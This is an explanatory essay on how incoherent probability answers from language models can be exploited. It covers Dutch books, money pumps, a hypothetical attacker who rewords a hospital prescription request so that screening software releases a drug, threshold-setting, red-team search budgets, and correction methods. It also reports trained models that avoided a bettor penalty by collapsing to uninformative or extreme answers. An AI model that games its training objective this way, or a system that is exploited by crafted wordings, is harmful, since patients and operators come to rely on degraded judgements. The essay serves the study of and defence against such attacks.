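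### When a contradiction can do harm

Both methods of attack work only if the system acts on the model's answers and the attacker controls part of the input. A pharmacist who reads every request and treats the model's number as advice may be misled, but the attacker can't get the drug released just by rewording the request. If staff picked medicines from a list of standard codes, an attacker couldn't choose between brand and generic names. Chatbot users, however, can normally choose the wording, language and format.

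That freedom can extend to the role a model plays. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends testing coherence with the model in one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. This is a sensible way to measure coherence, but it would not cover an attacker who can assign the role. If the model answers 3% when told "you are a cautious pharmacist" and 1.2% when told "you are an experienced pharmacist", the attacker can use the second prompt and the software will release the prescription, whether or not the difference counts as incoherence.

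Limiting stakes helps much more against betting than against an attacker who chooses which answer to get. If the betting firm accepts at most $10 from each customer on each event, a 7-cent price difference earns the attacker very little. The hospital can't limit the stakes this way, because they depend on what the drug does to the patient. It could, however, limit which drugs the software may release without review.

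Repeated attempts are also easier for the firm to notice than for the hospital. The bettor must leave two opposite trades in the firm's books, and the firm can match them if it recognises the event and the customer, though using two accounts would make this harder. The hospital attacker may have several requests held while looking for a wording that works. But if they search on their own copy of an open model, or learn the wording from someone else, the hospital sees only one ordinary request.

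### Refusing the bets

The simplest objection to Dutch book arguments is that a person can decline to bet. The theorem guarantees a loss only if someone places and settles the bets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The encyclopedia also describes the philosopher Alan Hájek's "Czech book", which reverses the bets. If a person's faulty prices guarantee a loss on one set of bets, that person would be guaranteed a win by taking the other side of every bet at the same prices.

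These objections are less useful to a firm that has promised to trade. The encyclopedia describes a competitive setting in which both sides try to maximise their gain, the agent must bet, and the opponent picks the size and direction of each bet. Faulty prices can then bankrupt the agent. An automated market that accepts every order is close to this setting, and an attacker has no reason to choose the losing side.

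Many defenders of the Dutch book argument don't rely on actual losses. Frank Ramsey, who gave an early version of it in 1926, objected that an incoherent person's choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". On this reading, the Dutch book only illustrates that the person evaluates options inconsistently. Even this reading is disputed, because a person may reasonably be unsure of a complicated logical truth, and that uncertainty alone makes them incoherent.

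Ramsey's complaint applies to the hospital system because its action depends on whether the list uses brand or generic names. The system can't avoid this problem by declining to bet, since nobody has offered it a bet.

### Considering the offers together

Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, argues that a logically competent agent who prefers more money to less can be exploited only if it decides on each offer separately. If the agent were shown the India–Pakistan trades as a package, it would see the certain loss of $70 and refuse the package, though it could still accept one of the trades.

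Rabinowicz doesn't think this shows confusion about the bets. The value of a package doesn't have to equal the sum of the values of its parts. For example, a knife and fork together are more useful than two knives, even if a knife is more useful than a fork. He therefore treats coherence as protection for those who make decisions one at a time. If considering everything together is too difficult or takes too many resources, coherent beliefs are safer.

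Language models often can't consider the offers together because each conversation is separate, so only the attacker sees both answers. Philosophers usually treat exploitation as proof of irrationality only if the exploiter knows no more than the victim, since losing to someone better informed isn't irrational. By that standard, the India–Pakistan trade may not prove the model irrational, but the firm still loses the $70.

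A firm could combine all its trades on the same event and check the total before accepting another. The hospital has nothing to combine once the attacker has found the wording that works, because the attacker then submits only that wording.

### Looking ahead

Another objection applies when the bets are spread over time. If the firm with the building project knows what the attacker plans to offer tomorrow, it can foresee the loss and refuse today's trades. Rabinowicz answers with an argument from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which a persistent attacker makes tomorrow's offer whatever the firm does today.

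The firm expects to accept that offer, because tomorrow's price will be fair by the model's forecast at that time. Today's forecast implies that selling the 100 contracts tomorrow will, on average, bring in $50 and cost $70. The firm therefore expects to lose $20 on that sale whether or not it trades today. If the attacker adds a few cents to each of today's trades, accepting them looks better than refusing. The three trades together then guarantee a loss of just under $20.

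A similar dispute concerns *money pumps*, which exploit preferences instead of probabilities. Suppose an AI purchasing agent prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and already has a contract with A. An exploiter offers a swap to C, then to B, and finally back to A for a small fee. An agent that takes each offer it likes ends up back with A, minus the fee, while one that looks ahead takes C and then stops.

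*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a version that works even on an agent that plans ahead. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A for a small fee, which would end the offers. If the agent refuses, it may swap A for B. If it refuses that too, it may swap A for C. The agent reasons backwards. It would take C at the last stage, so at the second stage it is choosing between B and C, and it would take B. At the first stage, it is therefore choosing between B and paying the fee to keep A, and it prefers to pay. It could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. A longer series of offers can raise the price to over $1 million.

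The agent could avoid this by making a plan at the start and keeping to it. Gustafsson argues that this response runs into problems when spelled out in detail. Rabinowicz accepts that it would work but thinks it is often impractical, since people can't always bind their future selves. Software might keep to a plan more reliably than a person, but it would need to remember the plan between conversations.

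Money pumps are also less effective against an agent with gaps in its preferences, meaning pairs of options that it neither ranks nor regards as equally good. Such an agent can refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down. This rule again requires memory, but if the agent knows the offers in advance and its other preferences are consistent, it can follow the rule without ever acting against a preference. Money pumps therefore don't prove that every capable AI will develop a complete and coherent set of preferences.

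The hospital system gains nothing from foresight. Its attacker makes one request, and there is no later offer to anticipate.

### Acting coherently on incoherent answers

A model might give inconsistent numbers but still make consistent decisions. Smolin and Wilder provide some evidence for this. For each case, they inferred a single degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. With the most capable models, the predictions ranked the cases correctly between 80% and 95% of the time. They suggest that even weaker models' contradictory answers may reflect one underlying belief that the model converts into numbers inconsistently.

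This objection is the only one that could protect the hospital, and only if the model made the final decision. In the example, the software compares the model's stated number with 2%, so a more consistent belief behind that number would have no effect. The same is true of a firm that trades automatically at the model's stated price.

### How much real exploitation is on record?

The evidence for both kinds of attack comes from calculations and laboratory tests. Andrews and Sarkar, Filbry and colleagues, and Dragonevskiy calculated what a bettor could win from the answers they had recorded, without taking money from anyone. Smolin and Wilder used survey data, transcripts of finished games and past experiments, so no patient's treatment depended on the answers. Andrews cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025) as observing that Dutch books and money pumps can directly exploit language models, but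 this does not show that such losses have occurred.

None of these studies documents an attack on an AI trader, negotiator or forecaster in commercial use, so they can't show how often such attacks happen or how much they cost. Incident reports might not show this either. A trader's unexplained losses would at least prompt questions, but a hospital that released a prescription based on an estimate of 1.2% would have no reason to suspect that a differently worded question would have produced 3%.

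## Must a safety threshold be set against the worst case?

A *tolerance threshold* is the amount of incoherence an operator accepts in a system it uses. The hospital that screens prescriptions with a language model could base its threshold on the average incoherence in random tests, on the worst case, or on the found worst case, which is the largest contradiction found in a search with a stated budget. The right choice depends mainly on who chooses the model's inputs.

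### When an average is enough

An average failure rate is enough if the inputs don't depend on where the model fails. Fluri and colleagues tested a task that nearly meets this condition. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo the demographic details, arrest reason and criminal record of 1,560 suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They also made ten altered versions of each record, some clearly worse and some clearly better. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one.

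A defendant could hardly exploit this fault, since doing so would require committing another crime. The input is a few facts about the defendant, so there is also little to reword. A court would need to know how often such errors affect the defendants who come before it, which can be estimated from a random sample of real cases. A limit on the worst case would require the developer to fix faults in records that no defendant has. An error rate of 5% may still be too high, but a rate is the right kind of figure to debate.

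### When someone chooses the inputs

The hospital is in a different position because the people who send requests choose the wording. Suppose only one honest request in a million uses a wording that misleads the model. An attacker who knows that wording will use it every time, so the hospital can't rely on it being rare.

Both arguments fit into one calculation. Consider only the prescriptions that a pharmacist ought to check, and let a be the share of them that come from attackers. The *natural failure rate*, r, is the share of the other prescriptions that the software releases by mistake. The attacker's success rate, s, is the share that an attacker can get released within a given search budget. The expected share of wrong releases is

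H = (1 − a) × r + a × s.

With invented figures of a = 1%, r = 0.1% and s = 60%, H is 0.099% + 0.6%, or about 0.7%. Attackers send one request in a hundred but cause about six sevenths of the wrong releases. A hospital that had tested only random requests would expect a rate of 0.1%. Halving r, the model's error rate on ordinary requests, would lower H only to 0.65%, while halving s, the attackers' success rate, would lower it to 0.40%. With r and s unchanged, attackers cause more than half of the wrong releases once they send more than about one request in 600.

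H, the hospital's overall rate, is a weighted average of r, the rate under random testing, and s, the rate under attack. Without attackers, H equals r, and random tests are all the hospital needs. If the hospital has no idea how many requests come from attackers, H could be anywhere between r and s, so the only safe assumption is that it equals the higher one. This is the best argument for setting the threshold against an attacker, because a limit that has to hold whoever sends the requests must hold even if they all come from attackers.

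A hospital that can put an upper bound on the share of attackers can be less strict. Suppose it accepts a wrong-release rate of 0.2%, and the natural failure rate is again 0.1%.

| Share of requests from attackers | Highest success rate the hospital can accept |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 5% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 100% | 0.2% |

If only one request in a thousand comes from an attacker, the hospital can tolerate a model that attackers always defeat. At one in a hundred, attackers' success rate has to fall from 60% to about 10%. But this calculation counts all wrong releases as equally harmful. If attackers prefer the most dangerous drugs, wrong releases to them need more weight, and the acceptable success rates are lower.

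### Honest users who reword

People with no bad intentions can also select inputs. If the software holds a clerk's request, the clerk may suspect a typing mistake and enter the medicines again, this time by brand name, and may keep trying until the software releases the prescription. The clerk therefore keeps any error that leads to a release and discards the answers that don't, as an attacker does.

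If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong release, five attempts would raise the chance to nearly 0.5%. Errors on related wordings tend to occur together, so the real increase would probably be smaller. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, trying five paraphrases instead of one raised GPT-5's error rate by a factor of about 2.6. The same factor would raise the hospital's natural failure rate from 0.1% to 0.26%, which is above its 0.2% limit before a single attacker appears. (Their paraphrases came from a model trained to cause errors, so honest rewording may well do less.)

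A random test that asks each question once misses this effect. To measure the natural failure rate, testers have to copy what users do after an unwelcome answer, including how often they try again.

### Can anyone estimate the share of attackers?

Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, argues that engineers shouldn't assign probabilities to attacks. His example is a device that cuts off the electricity when current leaks. Suppose it has malfunctioned once a year in use, and engineers accept that rate in their safety analysis. An intruder who can reprogram the device could make it malfunction every day, and the analysis would no longer apply.

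Whether anyone does this depends on social factors, which can change while the device stays the same. Ladkin asks what the "probability" is that someone with a working attack has just quarrelled with a lover and wants to cause damage. He prefers to grade a security risk by how many obstacles to an attack remain. The risk is lowest when nobody knows about the weakness. It rises when someone discovers the weakness, again when someone works out how to exploit it, and again when the attacker has a way into the system. He combines this grade with the severity of the possible harm.

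The objection applies to the hospital. As long as nobody knows that brand names lower the model's answer, people use them only by chance. If someone posts the trick on a forum, the share of attackers, a, could rise overnight with no change in the model. The share also depends on the success rate, because people are more likely to try an attack that works. A hospital that estimated a at 0.1% last year, and accepted a high success rate on that basis, could be badly wrong this year.

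This is a good reason not to rely on a single estimate of a. The formula can still show how high a would have to be before attackers mattered. In the example, that was about one request in 600, and a hospital can judge whether that is plausible without knowing the exact share. The success rate depends on the system and the search budget, so testers can measure it without guessing at anyone's motives.

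### The limits in use

Researchers have used several numerical limits on incoherence, but they did not derive them from harm. Fluri and colleagues call a violation "strong" if its score is above 0.2, and they give no derivation of that figure. What a score of 0.2 means depends on the check. For an event and its negation, or for several wordings of one event, it is a discrepancy of 20 percentage points. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between two products of probabilities that should be equal, so a difference of just over 0.04 counts as strong. GPT-4 exceeded the limit on 10.9% of negation checks and 58.8% of Bayes' rule checks, and part of that gap may come from the scoring.

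Paleka and colleagues describe their limit of 0.01 on the logarithmic-market measure as a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers have to choose. They wanted some tolerance because they wouldn't discard a model for giving a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next. That is sensible when comparing forecasters, but it doesn't establish how much a discrepancy could harm someone who acts on the forecast.

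Dragonevskiy used his limit of 0.05 only to decide whether to continue his project and did not claim that a model with a profit of 0.049 was safe to use.

None of these researchers proposed a safety limit for hospitals, but an operator who needs a number might use one of theirs. The next table applies each limit to a single pair of wordings, with the hospital's cut-off at 2%. One of the wordings gives 1.9%, so the software releases the prescription.

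| Limit | What it measures | Highest answer the other wording could give without breaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (Fluri and colleagues) | Difference between the answers | About 22% |
| 0.05 (Dragonevskiy) | Arbitrage profit | About 12% |
| 0.01 (Paleka and colleagues) | Logarithmic-market measure | About 5.5% |

Even under the strictest limit, an attacker could obtain a drug that the model would otherwise score at nearly three times the cut-off. The two answers in the hospital example, 3% and 1.2%, pass all three limits, although they lead to different decisions.

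### Deriving a tolerance from the decision

The hospital can derive a more useful limit from its own cut-off, starting with the distance between the cut-off and the model's answer. If the ordinary wording gives 3%, the answer is 1 point above the cut-off, so any rewording that lowers it by more than 1 point changes the decision. Arbitrage profit is half the difference between the two answers, so the limit for this prescription is 0.005. The actual profit, 0.009, exceeds it.

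This rule would be impossible to meet if it applied to every prescription. Some prescriptions score 2.01%, where almost any change in the answer matters. But the reasoning behind the cut-off shows that wrongly releasing a prescription so close to it does very little harm on average.

Suppose a review always catches an interaction, and a missed interaction is 50 times as bad as doing a review. If the risk is p, the expected loss, measured in reviews, is 50p for releasing the prescription and 1 for holding it. The two are equal at a risk of 2%, which is why the hospital put its cut-off there. Above that point, releasing a prescription adds an expected loss of 50p − 1 compared with holding it, which is 0.05 reviews at a risk of 2.1%, 0.5 at 3% and 4 at 10%. For any cut-off t set this way, the extra loss is p/t − 1.

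Now suppose that the ordinary wording gives the correct risk, and that no rewording lowers the answer by more than d. A rewording can then release only prescriptions with a risk below t + d, so the extra cost is always less than d/t. If the hospital wants to keep this cost below R reviews per prescription, it needs

d ≤ R × t, or an arbitrage profit of at most R × t / 2.

For a system with R = 0.5 and a cut-off of 2%, the answer may fall by at most 1 percentage point, and the limit on arbitrage profit is 0.005. For a system with the same R and a cut-off of 50%, the answer may fall by up to 25 points, and the limit is 0.125. The second limit is 25 times the first, so no single limit can suit both systems.

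The direction of the change also matters, so each kind of attack needs its own limit. Only a wording that lowers the answer helps an attacker who wants a prescription released. Someone who wanted to swamp the pharmacists with needless reviews would look for wordings that raise the answer on prescriptions that start below the cut-off.

The hospital could also lower the cut-off without changing the model. If the most harmful wording found divides the odds by about 2.5, the model can score a 2% risk as 0.8%. Holding every prescription that scores 0.8% or more would still catch that risk, but it would require more reviews.

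These calculations assume that the model's answer to the ordinary wording is accurate. If the true risk is 10% and the model outputs 1% under every wording, its outputs are coherent, but the software still releases the drug. A tolerance for incoherence limits only the additional harm that a change of wording can cause.

### What philosophers say about being nearly coherent

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* that people benefit from being less incoherent even if nobody can be fully coherent. Her argument is that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is some way of moving towards coherence that is guaranteed to improve accuracy and also reduces the loss that a Dutch book can guarantee. Dragonevskiy cites De Bona and Staffel (2017) for the same idea that the benefits of coherence come in degrees.

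This supports measuring incoherence by degrees, as arbitrage profit does. It does not show what degree is low enough, because every further reduction in the right direction brings some improvement.

In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Jason Konek accepts the general strategy but disputes the use of betting losses to measure practical value. He gives the example of Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads. Joshua correctly gives heads a probability of 20%, but he also gives tails 20%. A bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.3 per unit staked against him. The nearest coherent probabilities are 50% and 50%, which would remove that profit.

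They would also lead Joshua to make a worse decision. Suppose he can choose between a cautious option, which pays 3 if the coin lands heads and 4 if it lands tails, and a risky one, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The risky option is better whenever the chance of heads is below one third. With his original answer of 20% for heads, Joshua picks the risky option, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he raises that answer to 50%, he picks the cautious one, which is worth 3.8. In another of Konek's comparisons, answers of 20% and 79.4% are slightly incoherent, but for any choice between two options they lead to a decision that is, on average, at least as good as the one 50% and 50% would lead to.

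Konek concludes that vulnerability to a Dutch book proves that a person's probabilities are needlessly bad at guiding action, but that the size of the vulnerability is a poor measure of how bad they are. He proposes measuring how far the person's chosen actions fall short of the best ones, using a weighted average over the decisions the person may face. The weights can reflect how likely each cut-off is to arise, or how much the person cares about it. If a system has one fixed cut-off, all the weight falls on it. The hospital's tolerance follows the same reasoning because it is based on the harm from wrong releases, not the size of the contradiction.

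The right measure also depends on its purpose. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, looks for measures of how incoherent a whole set of probabilities is, and favours a particular Dutch book measure and a matching distance measure. An operator comparing two models for general use might want such an overall figure, but it may not reveal a pair of answers that an attacker could use, and one such pair is enough for an attack.

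*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) shows that an incoherent person who updates by Bayes' rule can become more or less coherent, depending on the data. If the same is true of a language model, it could pass a test and then exceed the limit on incoherence after reading new documents, without any change to the model itself. The test would therefore need to include the kinds of document the model will see in use.

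*Accuracy and Coherence*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, argues that past a certain point, making people's judgements more accurate often makes them less coherent. Coherence then has to be weighed against other goals. This gives the hospital a reason not to demand zero incoherence, since a slightly less coherent model that estimates the risks better could release fewer dangerous prescriptions.

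### How engineers separate accidents from attacks

Safety engineers have long dealt with systems that can fail by accident or sabotage, and their standards treat the two differently. IEC 61508 is an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic control systems. Bell, a former chair of the International Electrotechnical Commission's working group on functional safety, distinguishes random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear, from systematic faults, such as design mistakes.

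The standard's best-known numbers concern random hardware failures. Lundteigen and Rausand describe the standard's four safety integrity levels in *Concepts and Requirements*. At level 1, the allowed probability of a protective function failing when needed is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. At level 4, it is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

These ranges do not fit the hospital's software, because the model's response to brand names is a systematic fault that recurs whenever someone uses them, not a result of wear. If the ranges were applied anyway, the natural failure rate of 0.1% would put the software on the border between levels 2 and 3, but an attacker's 60% success rate would put it well short of level 1.

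IEC 61508 treats attacks separately from the failure rate. According to the clauses of the 2010 edition quoted in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, engineers must consider hazards from reasonably foreseeable "malevolent or unauthorised action", and should then carry out a security threat analysis. For guidance, the standard refers them to another series, IEC 62443. The chapter criticises this arrangement because IEC 61508 requires no specific protective measures. Practice also varies on Ladkin's point about probabilities, since IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants, calls for the likelihood of security events.

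IEC 61508 doesn't cover medical systems, so it would not govern the hospital, but the division between accident and attack is still a useful model. One way to specify the attacker is to use the four security levels in IEC 62443, which are graded by the attacker's means and motivation. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles* describes the highest level as protection against sophisticated attacks by people with extended resources, specialist skills and high motivation. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists typical attackers for each level.

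A hospital could turn these levels into search budgets for testing a language model. The last column below is an illustration and does not come from the standard.

| Level | Typical attacker | Possible search for harmful wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody; protects against unintentional errors | A clerk rewords a held request up to five times |
| 2 | Disgruntled employees and amateurs with few resources | 100 rewordings by hand, including tricks already posted online |
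| 3 | Activists and organised crime | 10,000 queries, with another model writing and selecting the rewordings |
| 4 | States and other well-resourced groups | Specialists with a copy of the model and access to its internal workings |

The main advantage of using the worst case found in testing is that the hospital can decide which attackers it must withstand, rather than defend against every imaginable attacker or pretend that there are none. It then gives its testers resources similar to those attackers' and sets a limit on how often the testers may succeed.

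Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk AI systems. It requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It separately requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses, including through inputs designed to make a model err. The article sets no numerical limit for either. It is unclear whether a patient who is entitled to submit a request, but words it cleverly, counts as an unauthorised third party.

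These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Would a worst-case limit forbid every system?

One objection to any worst-case limit is that no chatbot could meet it, since nobody can check every wording a user might type. A limit on the true worst case would therefore exclude careful and careless systems alike and give developers little reason to be careful.

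The objection is sound for the true worst case of a system that accepts free text, but it does not apply to a limit on what a stated search finds. A hospital can test such a limit in a manageable number of steps. It draws dangerous prescriptions at random from its records and gives a tester, say, 1,000 queries to get each one released. The share released estimates s for that budget. If the tester fails on all of the first 30 prescriptions, using 30,000 queries, the hospital can be 95% confident that this tester's success rate is below about 10%. The hospital could accept that rate if 1% of requests came from attackers. Showing a rate below 2.1% would require the tester to fail on about 140 prescriptions in a row.

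In this test, the prescriptions are selected at random and the tester chooses the wordings. This represents a patient who wants one particular drug and can vary only the wording. A clinic that earns money from every prescription it fills could also choose which ones to submit, and would favour those the model handles worst. To represent such a clinic, the hospital would have to let the tester choose the prescriptions too.

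A more serious weakness is that a system can pass because the search for failures was poor. A developer who wants to sell the system has little incentive to search hard, and running 1,000 queries shows little if they are badly chosen. The hospital should therefore have someone independent carry out the search, and should record the method and level of access as well as the number of queries. It should also repeat the test when better methods appear, because a system that withstood last year's search may fail this year's. Fluri and colleagues also warn against trusting a model absolutely just because it passes simple checks.

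Under a strict limit, the operator can also restrict how the model is used instead of rejecting it. The hospital could replace free text with a list of standard drug codes, or let the software release only drugs that rarely cause serious harm. Either change might let the hospital use a model that would fail the test if it had sole control over every prescription. If neither change is practical and testers still succeed too often, a pharmacist should make the decision.

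## What does it cost to lower the worst case?

An operator whose system fails its test can wait for a better model, use more computation on each answer, correct the answers, retrain the model, or restrict what an attacker can do with it. Researchers have mostly measured these remedies by average incoherence. A remedy that halves the average may not change the few contradictions that an attacker would use.

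### Why a larger model may not be enough

Waiting for a larger model takes little effort, but Dragonevskiy's proof gives a reason to doubt that it will work. The proof considers two authors, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it. A larger model predicts their texts better, so its answers move closer to two conflicting figures, 60% for a formal question and 40% for an informal one, rather than to a single answer.

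The model's answers are coherent within either style, because a mixture of two coherent authors is also coherent. The contradiction appears only when someone compares answers across the two styles.

The size of the gap depends on how evenly the authors divide over the claim. The proof assumes equal amounts of text from each. If 90% of the text came from the author who asserts the claim, the same calculation would give 93% for a formal question and 86% for an informal one. At 99%, it would give 99.3% and 98.5%. The proof therefore predicts large contradictions about disputed claims and small ones where nearly everyone agrees. This doesn't fit one of Dragonevskiy's own results very well. Qwen2.5-7B contradicted itself badly about which of two rivers is longer, though writers rarely dispute this. He links that failure to facts the model was uncertain about, which would be a different cause.

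The proof also assumes that the model has learned only to predict text. Companies train chatbots further to follow instructions, and that training could reward a model for giving the same answer in both styles. The four models that Dragonevskiy measured had all gone through ordinary instruction training and still gave different answers across formats. But the proof doesn't rule out that training aimed at the inconsistency could fix it.

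The two larger Qwen models had almost no incoherence within a single format, but this was partly because they were certain of nearly everything, so it is not clearly a benefit of size. He later measured how extreme the models' answers were, on a scale from 0 for an answer of 50% to 1 for complete certainty. The smallest model mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.7, while the larger two scored close to 1 on almost every kind of question. SmolLM3-3B, from a different company, was much more confident about real facts than about invented characters, as it should be. The larger Qwen models' overconfidence may therefore come from how Alibaba trained them and not from their size.

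### Spending more on each answer

More computation makes the chess engine Leela more consistent, but Fluri and colleagues found that eight times as much look-ahead cut its failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. On a log-log plot, the number of failures fell almost in a straight line as look-ahead increased. If that line continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take between 160 and 6,100 times as much look-ahead, depending on the size of the failures. An attacker who searches for bad positions can also undo some of this improvement.

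For language models, more computation usually means more reasoning before the answer. According to Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) found that models followed the axioms of rational preference much better when they reasoned more. Those axioms concern choices between options, so the result is only indirect evidence about probabilities.

Another way to use more computation is to ask the same question several times and average the answers. The profit against the averaged answers is never higher than the average profit against the separate rounds. Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five rounds from GPT-OSS-120B and found only a modest improvement. In 95% of cases the five answers were identical, so the operator would use five times as much computation mostly to get the same number again.

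Averaging should help more with a model whose reasoning leads to a different answer each time, but it can't remove a difference that the wording causes every time. After a thousand repetitions, the hospital would still get 3% for generic drug names and 1.2% for brand names.

### Asking related questions together

Andrews and Sarkar got a far larger gain without extra queries by putting all 14 questions about a share's next-day return into one prompt. GPT-OSS-120B's arbitrage profit fell almost to zero, and what remained was about as large as rounding alone would produce.

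Smaller groups gave mixed results. The mean profit fell below the level for separate questions when each prompt asked about an event and its negation, but rose above it when the two events were more loosely connected, such as ranges that partly overlap. Adding a second question to a prompt can therefore make the result worse.

An operator who can list every possible outcome could also have the software request the probability of each one in a single prompt, scale the answers so that they add up to one, and calculate all other probabilities by addition. No Dutch book could exist against the results, though they could still be wrong.

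Both methods require the operator to know the questions in advance. A forecasting service's customers ask questions in separate conversations, and the service can't tell which questions will be related. The hospital's attacker sends one request in one wording, so the model receives the other wording only if the hospital's own software writes it.

### Writing the missing questions

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that writes the missing questions. Given a question, it generates logically related ones and asks the model for a forecast on each. It then finds the consistent set of probabilities that would earn a trader the most against the model's answers, and returns that set's probability for the original question.

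When the model answers two wordings of the same question, the program averages the logarithms of the odds. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers of 3% and 10% to the India–Pakistan questions would become about 5.5%. When the model answers questions about an event and its negation, the program subtracts the negation's probability from 100% before averaging in the same way.

The corrected answers can still contradict each other. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it, and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first answer using the second, which gives about 55%, and the second using the third, which gives about 65%. The corrected answers are still 10 points apart, even though the first two questions mean the same thing. Running the program on its own output narrows the gap if the answers converge as the chain of paraphrases grows longer.

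That repetition is expensive. Covering all ten of their checks takes 49 language model calls per question, and each further level multiplies that number by 49. Paleka and colleagues estimated that with GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model from 2024, one level would cost about 2 cents per question and four levels about $2,500. They therefore tested only versions that correct for one or two checks. Correcting for negation alone at four levels takes 16 forecasts per question, plus the calls that write the questions.

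The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini failed three of the checks on news questions, with and without the program. The evidence check requires the probability of A to equal the average of its probabilities if B happens and if B doesn't, weighted by the chance of each. The last two columns give the logarithmic-market measure V, averaged over all ten checks, and the Brier score. Lower is better for both.

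| Version | Fails negation | Fails two wordings | Fails "A and B" | Mean V, all checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 43% | 27% | 20% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Corrected for negation, four levels | 9% | 17% | 65% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Corrected for wording, four levels | 44% | 3% | 12% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Corrected for both, four levels | 6% | 2% | 39% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Corrected with the evidence check, four times | 53% | 18% | 5% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

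Correcting for negation worked well on negation but more than tripled the failures on "A and B". The program adjusts each answer using that question's negation, without checking whether the new figures for A, B and both are still consistent. Overall incoherence rose by half, and the forecasts became less accurate.

The evidence check gave the best overall result, but the failure rate on negation still rose while the mean size of the contradictions fell. Two versions improved the Brier score a little and two made it worse. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the program does not reliably improve accuracy or results on checks it doesn't correct for. An attacker who knew that a firm had corrected its model for negation would bet on questions about A, B and both together.

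### Moving answers to the nearest coherent set

A simpler correction starts from questions that the software has already asked and moves the answers to the nearest coherent set. This is called *projection*. Dragonevskiy proves that the nearest set is one of those guaranteed to improve the Brier score, and by how much. Let q be the list of the model's answers, π the nearest coherent list, and w the list of what happened, with 1 for each event that occurred and 0 for each that didn't. If ‖x − y‖² is the sum of the squared differences between two lists, then

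‖π − w‖² ≤ ‖q − w‖² − ‖q − π‖².

Moving the answers to the nearest coherent list lowers the total squared error by at least the squared distance moved, whatever the outcome. This is because the coherent lists form a convex region, one with no dents, that contains every possible outcome. Moving from a point outside such a region to the nearest point inside brings you closer to every point in it. The guarantee also holds when the software enforces only some of the rules, because the region is then larger but still convex.

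Dragonevskiy tried projection on 206 pairs of statements about real facts, with the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B. The share of correct answers rose from 52.7% to 61.2% on pairs of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% on pairs of equivalent statements in two formats.

The fall is consistent with the proof, because the proof concerns squared error and these percentages are the share of answers on the right side of 50%. Suppose the model gives a true statement a probability of 55% in one format and 25% in the other. Projection moves both to 40%. The total squared error drops from 0.765 to 0.72, but the model had one answer right before and has none afterwards. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so a good answer can get worse.

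Such details can change what a system with a cut-off does. If the hospital asked about a prescription in both wordings and got 3% and 1.2%, projection would give 2.1%, and the software would hold the prescription for a pharmacist. Averaging the log-odds, as ArbitrageForecaster does, would give 1.9%, and the software would release it.

Either way, the attacker's wording gets half the weight. Averaging it with nine of the hospital's own standard wordings would cut its weight to a tenth, but make each request cost ten times as much.

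### Training a model against a bettor

The remedies discussed so far leave the model unchanged. Dragonevskiy also tried to train the incoherence out by penalizing the model for every bet that someone could win against it. His paper is an unreviewed preprint, but it tests this remedy directly and reports several failures by his own criteria.

In its final form, the quantity that training tries to reduce has three parts:

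loss = task loss + λ × bettor's profit + μ × (p − t)².

The task loss rewards correct yes-or-no answers about real facts. The bettor's profit is the arbitrage profit, calculated exactly for bets on a statement and its negation and for bets on one statement in two formats. In the last term, p is the model's probability for a statement, and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count.

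The first experiment left out the third part. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B four times with λ = 1, starting from different random seeds, and four times on the task alone for comparison. The bettor's median profit from negation was 0.003 for the λ = 1 models and 0.331 for the models trained on the task alone. But two of the four λ = 1 models did no better than chance on questions that required a chain of comparisons.

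He found two ways models had avoided losing to the bettor without learning anything useful. Some had moved to answering 50% for everything, which is coherent but uninformative. Others gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but no longer tracked the truth. One of the four runs avoided both problems, answering 85.5% of factual questions correctly and keeping its negation profit down to 0.006. So a good result was possible, but the loss did not favor it over a useless one.

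The second experiment added the third part, with λ = 0.3 and μ = 0.5, and used ten runs. Statements about invented characters were exempt, because 50% is an honest answer when there is no fact to know. Every 200 steps, Dragonevskiy scored the model's accuracy and coherence on separate questions, and he kept the best version at the end. He later trained models without the bettor to see which part was responsible for the results.

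| Training | Median profit, negation | Mean profit across formats | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% |
| Task only | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% |
| Task and truth term | 0.118 | 0.137 | — |
| Task, truth term and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% |

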